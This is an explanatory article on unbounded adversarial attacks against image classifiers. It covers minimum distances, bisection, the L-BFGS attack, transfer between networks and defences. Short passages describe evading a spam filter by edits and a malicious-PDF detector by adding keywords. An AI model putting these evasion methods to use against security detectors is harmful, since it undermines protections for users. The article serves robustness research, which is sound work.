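# Unbounded adversarial attacks: finding the smallest perturbation that fools a classifier, and why full robustness is impossible

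## Classifiers, perturbations and the distance to a wrong answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning system get it wrong, in a way that would not change a person's answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding that barely perceptible changes to a photograph could make a neural network misclassify it. An adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for such changes, or perturbations. Evaluations commonly run attacks under a preset limit on the size of the perturbation. An unbounded attack, or minimum-norm attack, has no such limit and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the system's answer. A large enough change will alter the answer of any classifier that gives more than one, so the useful result of an unbounded attack is the distance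 between the original input and the altered one, rather than whether the attack succeeded.

### Images, logits and regions

Nearly all the work on these attacks concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The classifier receives the picture as a list of n numbers. Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A grey image of h × w pixels is a list of hw numbers, and a colour image is a list of 3hw, with one number per pixel for each of red, green and blue (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). Every possible image is a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and perturbing an image moves its point.

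Three collections of labelled images recur throughout the literature. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 grey pixels, so n = 784. CIFAR-10, by Krizhevsky and two co-authors, contains 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck, so n = 3,072. The contest version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Classifiers often receive ImageNet pictures cropped to 224 × 224 colour pixels, as in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), so n = 150,528.

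The classifiers discussed here are mostly neural networks. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, build these up from neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves other sums unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Training adjusts the weights and biases using labelled examples. After training, these are fixed, and the network is a function that takes n numbers and returns one score per class.

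These scores are called logits. The logit of class k on image x is f_k(x), and the classifier's answer C(x) is the class with the highest logit. Many networks end with softmax, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one and that people read as probabilities. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so it never changes the answer.

The classifier assigns a class to every point of the cube, so it divides the cube into regions, one or more for each class it ever chooses. A decision boundary is where two classes tie for the highest logit. If the logits are linear functions of the pixels, the boundaries are flat and each region is a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. In a deep network, the boundaries bend. A ReLU network is still linear within small pieces of the cube, but there are many pieces and the slope changes from one to the next.

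### Gradients with respect to the input

The gradient of a score with respect to the input is a list of n slopes, one per pixel value. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when that value increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Training also uses gradients, but it adjusts the weights for fixed data, whereas an attacker adjusts the pixels and keeps the weights fixed. The computation is nearly the same. A forward pass through the layers produces the logits, and a backward pass applies the chain rule from the last layer to the first to obtain all n slopes at once.

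A toy case shows what the slopes are good for. Take an image of three pixels and a classifier with two classes, A and B, whose logits are

f_A(x) = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ and f_B(x) = 0.7.

On the image (0.2, 0.2, 0.5) the logit of A is 1.3, so the answer is A, with a lead of 0.6. The gradient of that lead is (2, 2, 1), so lowering the first pixel by 0.1 reduces the lead by 0.2, while lowering the third by the same amount reduces it by only 0.1. The decision boundary is the plane where 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ equals 0.7. In this example the gradient is the same everywhere, so the attacker needs to compute it only once. For a deep network the gradient holds only near the point where the attacker computed it, so most attacks take a step, recompute the gradient and step again.

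All this requires access to the network's weights. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and every parameter, and can run both the forward and backward passes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends assuming such an attacker by default, following the principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. A network that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold. The assumption is also reasonable in practice, since Carlini and Wagner point to earlier work in which attackers without access to the weights trained a substitute network, attacked it, and transferred the perturbations to the original.

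### Four norms

"Smallest perturbation" has no meaning until someone fixes a measure of size. Four are in common use, all written ℓp and loosely called norms. For a perturbation r with entries r₁, …, rₙ the general formula is

‖r‖_p = (|r₁|^p + … + |rₙ|^p)^(1/p),

which gives ℓ1 and ℓ2 directly and ℓ∞ in the limit of large p. The odd one out is ℓ0, a plain count of changed values and not strictly a norm, since doubling a perturbation leaves the count where it was. On a perturbation that changes three pixels by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 the four come out as follows.

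| Norm | What it measures | Size of (0.1, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of changed values | 3 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the changes, signs ignored | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length, √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) | 0.3 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.2 |

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note in *AttackBench* that perturbations go from sparse to dense as the norm goes from ℓ0 to ℓ∞. An ℓ0 attack may turn a few pixels completely black, while an ℓ∞ attack may change every pixel slightly. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count pixels rather than individual colour values, so a pixel adds one to their ℓ0 distance whether one of its colour values changed or all three. They also concede that none of these norms perfectly measures how different two images look to a person.

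The measured size of a perturbation also depends on n, sometimes heavily. If an attack shifts every value by one brightness level, 1/255, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.004 on any dataset, but the ℓ2 distance is 0.11 for an MNIST digit and 1.52 for an ImageNet picture. No one could see the change in either image, yet Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet classifier fail by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. An ℓ2 distance is hard to interpret without the image size, so some researchers rescale it. Szegedy and colleagues divide by √n, while Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, divide by the image's ℓ2 norm.

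### The minimum distance

With a norm in hand, the quantity that an unbounded attack is after has a short definition. The minimum distance of a classifier at the image x is

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ such that C(x + r) ≠ C(x) and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

It is the length of the shortest move from x, within the cube, that changes the classifier's answer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this length the robustness of the classifier at x, though they measure it in ℓ2 and do not require the move to stay within the cube.

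The minimum distances for the toy classifier can be calculated by hand. Class A leads by 0.6. Lowering all three pixels by t reduces that lead by 5t, so the ℓ∞ distance is 0.6 / 5 = 0.12. In ℓ2, the most efficient direction is directly opposite the gradient, whose length is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so the distance is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. In ℓ1, the smallest change alters only the pixels with slope 2, so the distance is 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. At exactly these distances the two classes tie, and any larger change in the same direction gives B. The minimum distance for a deep network can't be calculated this way. Szegedy and colleagues noted that finding the exact minimum is hard in general, so an attack returns an attack distance, the size of the smallest perturbation it found, which is always at least the minimum distance.

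The definition compares the new answer with the old one, whether or not the old one was right. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the smallest r that makes the answer differ from the true class. The two versions agree on every image the classifier gets right. On an image it gets wrong, the second version gives a distance of zero because no change is necessary, so a classifier with 80% accuracy has a distance of zero on a fifth of its inputs.

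A perturbation can change the true class of an image. If it redraws a 3 as a convincing 8, the classifier is right to change its answer. Petersen and Zech therefore require that a ground-truth classifier, a stand-in for human judgement, still put an adversarial example in the original class. The minimum distance carries no such requirement. It depends only on the classifier's regions, and it must be small before one can assume that the classifier is wrong about the perturbed image.

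Attacks also differ in which wrong answers count as success. An untargeted attack succeeds with any change of answer, as in the definition of Δ(x). A targeted attack names a class t in advance and looks for the smallest r with C(x + r) = t, which is how Szegedy and colleagues first posed the problem. The untargeted minimum distance is the smallest of the targeted ones, so an attacker could run a targeted search for every other class and keep the nearest result. This takes nine searches per image on MNIST and 999 on ImageNet, which is why Carlini and Wagner used a random sample of 100 target classes for ImageNet. Many untargeted attacks lower the score of the correct class, while targeted ones raise the score of another class, and Carlini and colleagues report that targeting each class in turn can give better results than a single untargeted run. Scionis and colleagues use a target class only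 to steer the search and accept any misclassification found along the way.

### Fixing the size or fixing the error

Any attacker wants two things, a wrong answer and a small perturbation, and they pull against each other. Cinà and colleagues sort attacks by which of the two they hold fixed. A bounded attack fixes the size. It takes a budget ε and a loss, a number that grows as the scores move away from the true class y, and it solves

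maximise loss(x + r, y) such that ‖r‖ ≤ ε and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

A bounded attack succeeds at a given budget if the best perturbation r it finds produces a wrong answer. It uses the whole budget and tends to finish well inside the wrong region, where the classifier's confidence in the wrong class is high. An unbounded attack requires a wrong answer and minimises the size of r, so ideally it stops just across the boundary.

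The usual measure for bounded attacks is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. At a budget of zero, this is the clean accuracy, the share it gets right without perturbation. Robust accuracy at any budget ε can be computed from the minimum distances. Some perturbation within ε makes the classifier get a correctly classified image wrong exactly when the image's minimum distance is at most ε (leaving aside ties on the boundary), so robust accuracy is the share of all images that are correctly classified and have a minimum distance greater than ε.

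Suppose five images have distances 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The classifier gets the first one wrong without any perturbation, so clean accuracy is 80%. Robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 0.2, 20% at 0.5, and zero from 0.9 onwards. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget ε gives the robustness curve. The distance also determines whether the answer for a single image holds at a given budget. In the toy classifier, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can reduce A's lead of 0.6 by at most 0.5, so the answer holds. A budget of 0.15 can reduce the lead by 0.75, which is enough to change the answer. Both results follow from the distance of 0.12, which lies between the two budgets, so no further search is needed.

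One run of a bounded attack shows only whether it succeeds on each image at a single ε, so testing a different budget requires a new run. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) argues that minimum-norm attacks are better suited to evaluating robustness for this reason. The advantage is mainly that they save computation, since, as Carlini and colleagues observe, a binary search over the budget for each image gets much the same information from a bounded attack. Both methods can overestimate but never underestimate the distance to a wrong answer, so a weak attack makes a classifier's robust accuracy look higher than it is.

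Unbounded attacks put no limit on ‖r‖, but most of them keep every pixel between 0 and 1, since a value outside that range corresponds to no image. Szegedy and colleagues included this condition when they first stated the problem, and Scionis and colleagues keep it, but the formula of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues omits it. Dropping the condition never increases the minimum distance and sometimes reduces it a good deal. In the toy example, an attacker who can use negative brightness needs to change only the first pixel, from 0.2 to just below −0.1. Within the valid range, no single pixel is enough, because setting either of the first two to zero removes only 0.4 of the lead and setting the third to zero removes 0.5. The ℓ0 distance is therefore 2 with the condition and 1 without it.

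## Why an attack without a size limit always succeeds

Suppose a classifier C labels an image x "cat" and gives at least one valid image z a different label. Let r = z − x. Then x + r = z, which lies in the cube, and C(x + r) = C(z) ≠ C(x). An attacker with no size limit can therefore use r to change the label. The minimum distance Δ(x) is at most ‖z − x‖, which can't exceed the diameter of the cube, the largest distance between any two of its points.

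The farthest points are opposite corners, such as the all-black and the all-white image, which differ by 1 in every value. The diameter is therefore 1 in ℓ∞ and √n in ℓ2, which comes to 28 for MNIST, about 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 388 for colour images of 224 × 224 pixels. No smaller bound holds for every classifier. One that answers "cat" on everything except the all-white image has an ℓ2 minimum distance of exactly √n at the all-black image. (Actual photographs lie much closer together than corners of the cube, so they set lower ceilings.)

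Only a constant classifier can resist an attack without a size limit, because it gives every input the same label, so there is no input z with a different one. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally large, such a classifier is right only 10% of the time.

The proof doesn't rely on gradients or continuity, so C could be a lookup table, a decision tree or a person instead of a neural network. The input could also be text instead of an image. The usual measure of distance between texts is edit distance, the minimum number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, which never exceeds the length of the longer text. If a spam filter blocks "win cash now" and passes "lunch at one", 12 edits are enough to turn the first message into the second and get it through, although it is then no longer spam. The space of texts has no finite diameter because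 texts can be arbitrarily long, but the proof only requires the distance between any two given texts to be finite, and it always is.

Carlini and colleagues expect every unbounded attack to reach 100% success, since it can, if necessary, replace the input with a real example from another class. They treat any failure as a fault in the attack.

### Bisection

The proof also gives a working attack. The attack starts with x and any image z that gets a different answer, at distance D, and tests the image halfway between them. If this midpoint gets the same answer as x, it replaces the end of the segment nearer x, and otherwise it replaces the other end. The segment is now half as long, and its ends still get different answers, so the answer changes somewhere between them. Repeating this k times shrinks the segment to length D/2^k. Even if x and z are opposite corners of the cube of 224 × 224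 colour images, 19 halvings locate a point where the answer changes to within 0.001. Every tested image is a blend of two valid images, so it is valid too.

For example, the toy classifier from the previous section classifies the image (0.2, 0.2, 0.5) as A and the black image (0, 0, 0), which is 0.574 away in ℓ2, as B. The point halfway to black is classified as B, and the points at 25%, 37.5% and 43.75% of the way are all classified as A. Halving the interval further converges on the boundary at about 46% of the way, which gives an attack distance of 0.265, compared with the true minimum of 0.2.

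Bisection therefore finds a point on the boundary, but usually not the nearest one. If the line passes in and out of a region several times, it may not even find the nearest crossing on that line. But it needs only the classifier's predicted label, not its logits or weights. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses bisection as one step of an attack that also needs only the label. For untargeted attacks, it gets the starting point z by mixing random noise into x until the label changes. For targeted attacks, it uses a test image from the target class. In ℓ∞, it bisects on the maximum change allowed to any pixel rather than on the position along a line.

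The first crossing an attack finds can be much farther from the original image than a good one. Their attack moves along the boundary after each bisection, then bisects again. In their targeted ℓ2 results on ImageNet, the median distance was 72 after 1,000 queries to the classifier and 11 after 20,000.

The same method works on text. An attacker lists the 12 edits that turn the spam message into the lunch invitation and tests the text that results from the first six. Each later test halves the range of edits in which the filter's decision changes, so four tests are enough to find two texts, one edit apart, that the filter treats differently.

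### Three definitions of being fooled

If an attack redraws a 3 as an 8 and the classifier answers 8, the attack succeeds by the definition of Δ(x), even though the classifier is right. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sort definitions of a successful attack by what they compare the classifier's new answer with. Here, T(x) is the true class of x, and x′ is the perturbed input.

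| Definition | The attack succeeds if | What survives an unbounded attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | C(x′) ≠ C(x) | constant classifiers only |
| Error region | C(x′) ≠ T(x′) | classifiers that are right on every possible input |
| Corrupted instance | C(x′) ≠ T(x) | no classifier, once two classes exist |

The three definitions agree when the classifier classifies x correctly and the perturbation is too small to change the true class. An attacker with no size limit can always make the perturbation large enough to change the true class, so the choice of definition matters for unbounded attacks.

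Prediction change is the case already proved. A perfect classifier fails by this definition, since it gives different answers to different things.

Under the error-region definition, an attack with no size limit succeeds on every input if the classifier is wrong about even one input z, because the attacker can change any other input to z. If the classifier makes no errors, no attack can succeed, and Diochnos and colleagues assign it infinite robustness. A constant classifier is the only kind that resists every attack under the prediction-change definition, but it fails under the error-region definition whenever there is a second class.

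It is very hard for a classifier to be right on every possible input. There are about 10^1888 possible grey images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, and most are noise with no obvious true class. Petersen and Zech label such inputs "nonrelevant" in the ground truth and don't count errors on them. For two classes, they show that a classifier has no adversarial examples of any size if it always picks the likelier class and every relevant input can occur in the data.

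A classifier can be right on all the data and still be wrong on relevant inputs that never occur in it. In a simplified version of an example in their book, inputs have two coordinates (a, b), the true class depends only on the sign of a, and b is zero throughout the data. A classifier that uses the sign of a + 10b is right on every data point, but it misclassifies (0.5, −0.06), which is only 0.06 from the data point (0.5, 0).

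Under the corrupted-instance definition, the classifier must give the original true class whatever the attacker does. If the attacker changes a cat photo and a dog photo into the same image, the classifier gives that image one answer, which is wrong for at least one of the two originals. The changes don't have to be large. Carlini and colleagues observe that an ℓ∞ change of 0.5 can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing at that budget. With no size limit, an attacker can make any classifier that gives at least two different answers wrong on every input. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right only on inputs of that class.

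Under the corrupted-instance definition, even the true rule can be fooled. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, give the example of bit strings whose class depends on whether a chosen group of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping one bit in the group changes the true class, so a single flip counts as fooling the correct rule on every input. They and Diochnos and colleagues both prefer the error-region definition, but it requires the true class of every perturbed input, whereas the corrupted-instance definition needs only the original input's label, which the dataset supplies. Most measurements therefore use the original label and rely on small budgets to keep the true class fixed.

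The definitions can also give very different distances. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that answer "yes" when every bit in some set is 1, on random strings of bits. Suppose the true rule checks 3 bits and the learned rule checks 40. On average, about 20 of those 40 bits are 0, and all of them must flip to change the learned rule's answer from "no" to "yes", so the mean prediction-change distance is about 20 bits. Their bound puts the mean error-region distance at no more than 4 bits, because the attacker only has to switch on up to 3 bits to make the true answer "yes" while the learned rule still wrongly answers "no". A prediction-change attack on such a rule would therefore give an average distance at least five times the average distance to an actual mistake.

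### Randomised answers

Some defences add randomness, for instance by putting noise on the image before classifying it, so the same input can get different answers. The proof still holds, because if the attacker turns x into z, the classifier's answers have the same probabilities as if z had been the original image. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) matches every randomised classifier with a deterministic one that returns the majority vote over infinitely many queries and has the same decision boundaries. The elementary result applies to this deterministic classifier, so an attack without a size limit can always change the randomised classifier's most likely answer, unless that answer is the same for every input.

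Randomness disrupts plain bisection because one false answer discards the half of the segment that contains the crossing. If 1 answer in 20 is false, all 20 halvings are correct only 36% of the time. Querying the classifier three times at each midpoint and taking the majority answer raises this to 86%. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested HopSkipJumpAttack on MNIST and found that falsifying 5% of the answers increased the median ℓ2 distance, divided by the square root of the image size, from 0.006 to 0.022.

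Their own version fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of the original answer along the line. It chooses the queries that reveal most about the curve's centre, its steepness and the noise level, and stops when further queries no longer save work later in the attack. The median distance stayed at 0.006 with 5% and with 10% of answers falsified. They also tested it on published defences that add noise, crop images at random or switch off random parts of the network, and found almost no extra robustness over the same network without randomness. Randomness left the boundary where it was and only slowed the attack, which took up to a million queries at high noise levels.

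### Declining to answer

Letting the classifier abstain doesn't prevent the attack under the prediction-change or corrupted-instance definitions, unless the classifier puts every input it accepts in the same class. If abstaining counts as a changed answer, it is one more class and the same proof applies. If it doesn't count, the attacker needs an input that the classifier accepts and puts in another class, such as a real image of that class.

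The error-region definition is different because a classifier that can abstain has to be right only on the inputs it answers. Rejecting every input guarantees zero errors but makes the classifier useless, so the question is how much it must reject. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) notes that without abstention, an attacker can find one mistake and repeat it endlessly. Its method looks at a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding what to reject. It searches for classifiers that agree with the trained one on the training data but disagree with it on much of the batch, and it rejects the inputs on which they disagree.

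The guarantee holds for test inputs from any distribution, and a similar one holds against a white-box attacker who chooses the batch after seeing the trained classifier. With n training examples, the error rate on the test inputs and the rejection rate on ordinary inputs both fall roughly as √(d/n), where d measures how rich the family of candidate rules is. The result assumes the true rule belongs to this family. It can't limit how many of the attacker's inputs the method rejects, and it shouldn't, since some may resemble nothing in the training data.

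*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that in two-class problems, abstaining can improve robustness only by worsening performance on unperturbed data. This holds however one chooses the inputs to reject.

Abstention can help more when the attacker has no limit on size but can't choose the direction. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who moves an input's features, the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, any distance along a random line. It assumes that the true class stays the same. If the classifier must always answer, there is at least one class for which the attack succeeds with probability close to one half or more on nearly all inputs of that class. This is because some class fills at most half the space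 in a large enough ball around the data, so a random point in the ball has at least an even chance of falling outside that class.

If the classifier answers only within a small distance τ of a training example and abstains elsewhere, the random line can cause an error only if it passes within τ of an example from another class. When all such examples are at least r away and τ is small enough compared with r, the probability of this shrinks exponentially with the number of features. The elementary proof requires an attacker who can deliberately move to z, which a random line almost never reaches.

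### Small perturbations

The success of unbounded attacks doesn't limit how robust a classifier can be to small changes. For example, an unbounded attacker can always fool a classifier that answers "light" if an image's mean brightness is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. But changing every pixel by at most t moves the mean by at most t, so the all-black image has an ℓ∞ minimum distance of 0.5. For a 28 × 28 image, the ℓ2 distance is 14, half the diameter of the cube. Petersen and Zech give a general bound for two classes. If the classifier's score is at least s away from zero at x and changes by at most L per unit of distance, no perturbation shorter than s/L can change the answer.

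At the other extreme, a classifier could add up the whole-number brightness levels of all the pixels and answer according to whether the total is odd or even. Changing any one pixel by one level, an ℓ∞ distance of 0.004, would then change the answer for any image. The elementary result applies to both classifiers. Proving that most inputs have wrong answers close by requires a further assumption about the classifier or the distribution of inputs, because on nearly black and nearly white images the brightness rule would withstand perturbations of almost 0.5.

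## The L-BFGS attack and its successor by Carlini and Wagner

Bisection usually misses the nearest point on the decision boundary. Szegedy and colleagues used gradients to search for it. Their targeted attack seeks the perturbation r with the smallest ℓ2 norm for which x + r stays within the pixel range and C(x + r) equals a chosen wrong class k.

The condition C(x + r) = k is either true or false, so it has no slope for a search to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a loss that falls as the network becomes more confident in class k, and solved

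minimise c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, k) such that x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

for a positive weight c. The usual choice of loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the softmax probability of class k. It is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and 0.01 when it is 99%. Later descriptions, such as the one in *Foolbox* (2017), a software library of attacks, use the squared length of r, which has a well-defined gradient even at r = 0.

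The attack has two nested searches. The inner one finds the best r for a fixed c, and the outer one looks for the best c.

### The inner search

Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, so it can need many small steps where the function is steep in some directions and shallow in others. Newton's method also uses the curvature, the rate at which each slope changes as each variable moves. It fits a bowl to the function and jumps to the bottom. But for n variables, the curvature is an n × n table. Tabacof and Valle re-implemented the attack in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) for ImageNet pictures with 146,523 values, which would require a table of more than 21 billion entries.

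A quasi-Newton method estimates the curvature from gradients it has already computed. Suppose the slope in one dimension is −4 at one point and −2 one unit further on. The slope is rising by 2 per unit. If that rate holds, it will reach zero after one more unit, so the method steps there next. With many variables, each step gives a pair of vectors, the change in position and the change in gradient. L-BFGS (L for "limited-memory", the other letters for the underlying method's four inventors) stores only the last few pairs. It combines them with the current gradient to get the next direction, without writing out the full curvature table. Tabacof and Valle stored 15 pairs, or about 4.4 million numbers, and allowed at most 150 steps.

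A variant called L-BFGS-B keeps the pixels between 0 and 1. At each step it uses the gradient to work out which pixels should stay at 0 or 1, holds those fixed, and applies the quasi-Newton step to the rest.

### The outer search

In the formula used by Szegedy and colleagues, c multiplies the distance from the original image, so a larger c penalizes distance more heavily. The smallest perturbation therefore comes from the largest c at which the result still belongs to class k. Szegedy and colleagues write that they search for the minimum c > 0 that meets this condition, which is incorrect if taken literally.

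This follows from two inequalities. Suppose c = a gives a perturbation of length p with loss P, and a larger value, c = b, gives one of length q with loss Q. Each perturbation minimizes c times the length plus the loss for its own c, so ap + P ≤ aq + Q and bq + Q ≤ bp + P. Adding these gives (b − a)q ≤ (b − a)p, so q is at most p. Raising c therefore never lengthens the perturbation, as long as the inner search finds the true minimum.

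Looking for the smallest constant makes sense if it multiplies the loss instead of the distance. Dividing the sum by c gives ‖r‖ + (1/c)·loss, which is minimized by the same r, so the largest weight on the distance corresponds to the smallest weight on the loss. Tabacof and Valle put their constant on the loss and look for the "lowest, but still feasible" value. They start with a tiny constant, double it until the network classifies the image as k, then bisect between that value and zero, keeping the last perturbation that worked. The two conventions are easy to mix up. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, keeps c on the distance but describes raising it until the attack succeeds, which makes success less likely.

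A one-dimensional example shows what the search does. The original is at t = 0, the boundary is at t = 1, and the attack minimises

c·t² + max(0, 1 − t).

Before the boundary, the slope of this sum is 2ct − 1, which is zero at t = 1/(2c). With c = 1, the search stops at t = 0.5 and fails. With c = 0.5, it reaches the boundary at t = 1. With any smaller c, it still stops there, because past the boundary the loss is zero and only the distance term is left. With this loss, even a literal search for the minimum c would therefore end at the boundary.

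Cross-entropy, by contrast, keeps falling after the answer has changed, since it equals log(1 + e^(1−t)) when the logit of class k leads by t − 1. With a small c, the search can therefore go far past the boundary.

| c | Stopping point with max(0, 1 − t) | Stopping point with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 (fails) | 0.33 (fails) |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 (fails) |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.68 |
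| 0.01 | 1 | 3.57 |

The largest c that succeeds gives the exact distance in both columns. Szegedy and colleagues note that their method is exact when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but that a neural network's loss generally isn't. For example, the loss could be the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(10(t−1))), which is one minus the probability of class k for a network with steeper logits. As c falls past about 0.62, the value of t that minimizes the sum jumps from almost 0 to about 1.16. No value of c gives the exact distance of 1, so the best possible result is about 16% too long.

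### Distances on ImageNet and MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues report finding, for every network and every sample they tried, an adversarial example barely distinguishable from the original. On AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, the average distortion over 64 pictures was 0.006508. They don't define distortion for this figure, but if it is the root-mean-square change per value, as for MNIST, it equals about 1.7 brightness levels out of 255. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, ran the attack on VGG16, a network from 2014, and measured an average of 0.0107 over 112 examples, or 2.7 levels.

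For MNIST, multiplying the root-mean-square distortion by √784 = 28 gives the ℓ2 distance. The networks in the table differ in their layers and in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. The distances are averages over training images, and the attack made each network misclassify all of them.

| Network | Test error | Root-mean-square distortion | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
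| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 neurons | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 neurons | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder features with a classifier on top | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

These figures are the distances the attack found, although the paper labels them minimum distortions. Bell trained another network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons and measured 0.089 over 900 examples, 37% more than the 0.065 in the table. The difference could come from the network or from the search.

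Random noise has to be much larger than the attack's perturbations to cause errors. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on either network with two hidden layers, although the attack fooled both every time with smaller perturbations. At 0.3, about five times the attack's distortion, the noise caused errors on 5% and 4.3% of the images. At 1, the digits are hardly readable, but 51% of the answers were still correct. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, including the gradient. The noise's effects on a score therefore largely cancel, whereas the attack changes each pixel so that the effects add up.

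### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues also tested the images perturbed for one network on the others. Each row below represents the network they attacked, and each column gives the share of those images that another network misclassified.

| Perturbed for | Linear 0.0001 | Linear 0.01 | Linear 1 | 100 neurons | 200 neurons | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear 0.0001 | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
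| Linear 0.01 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear 1 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100 neurons | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200 neurons | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Noise, deviation 0.1 | 5.0% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

The linear network with weight decay 1 misclassifies 21.2% of the training images even without any perturbation, so error rates of 21% to 25% in its column show little or no transfer. The perturbations that transfer best are also the largest, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their direction from that of their size.

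In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues kept the perturbation size roughly constant. They split the training images into two halves, trained two networks on one half and a third on the other, and perturbed test images. At a distortion of about 0.06, perturbations made for a network trained on one half caused error rates of 5.1% to 8.2% on networks trained on the other half, compared with 2.2% to 2.6% for noise of that size. When they scaled the same perturbations up to 0.1, the error rates rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of 0.1 still caused less than 3%. A minimum-norm perturbation stops just across one network's boundary. Its direction often works on another network too, but it is too short if that network's boundary is slightly further out.

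Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in extremely improbable pockets, scattered so densely that there is one near almost every image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that this makes transfer hard to explain, because separate networks would need pockets in the same places. They argued that networks behave almost linearly, so any large enough step roughly along the gradient of the loss will work, and that networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep network and gave them to two simpler classifiers. When a linear classifier and the deep network both got an image wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a classifier built from radial basis functions, which respond only near particular points.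 Goodfellow and colleagues say that their hypothesis doesn't explain all of the transferred mistakes.

Tabacof and Valle's measurements are also evidence against the idea that adversarial images lie in isolated pockets. They added random noise to 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, with 100 trials per image at each noise level. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original adversarial perturbation to move the images completely out of the wrong class. Classification was even more stable around the original images.

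### Evasion of malware detectors

In a separate line of work, security researchers developed gradient attacks at about the same time. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, they had studied how to evade linear spam filters for years, and some had begun to think that nonlinear classifiers might be safer. In one test on a malicious-PDF detector, the most aggressive evasion strategy worked for only 0.025% of the malicious files.

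*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, published in 2013 and posted online in 2017) showed that gradient descent could evade nonlinear classifiers too. The attack is bounded, meaning that it lowers the classifier's "malicious" score as far as possible within a maximum distance. Biggio and colleagues rejected stopping just past the boundary because a defender could undo the attack by slightly moving the detection threshold. For PDF files, distance meant the number of added keywords, since removing content can corrupt a file. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. An attacker who trained a substitute classifier on only 100 files did nearly as well as one who knew the real classifier.

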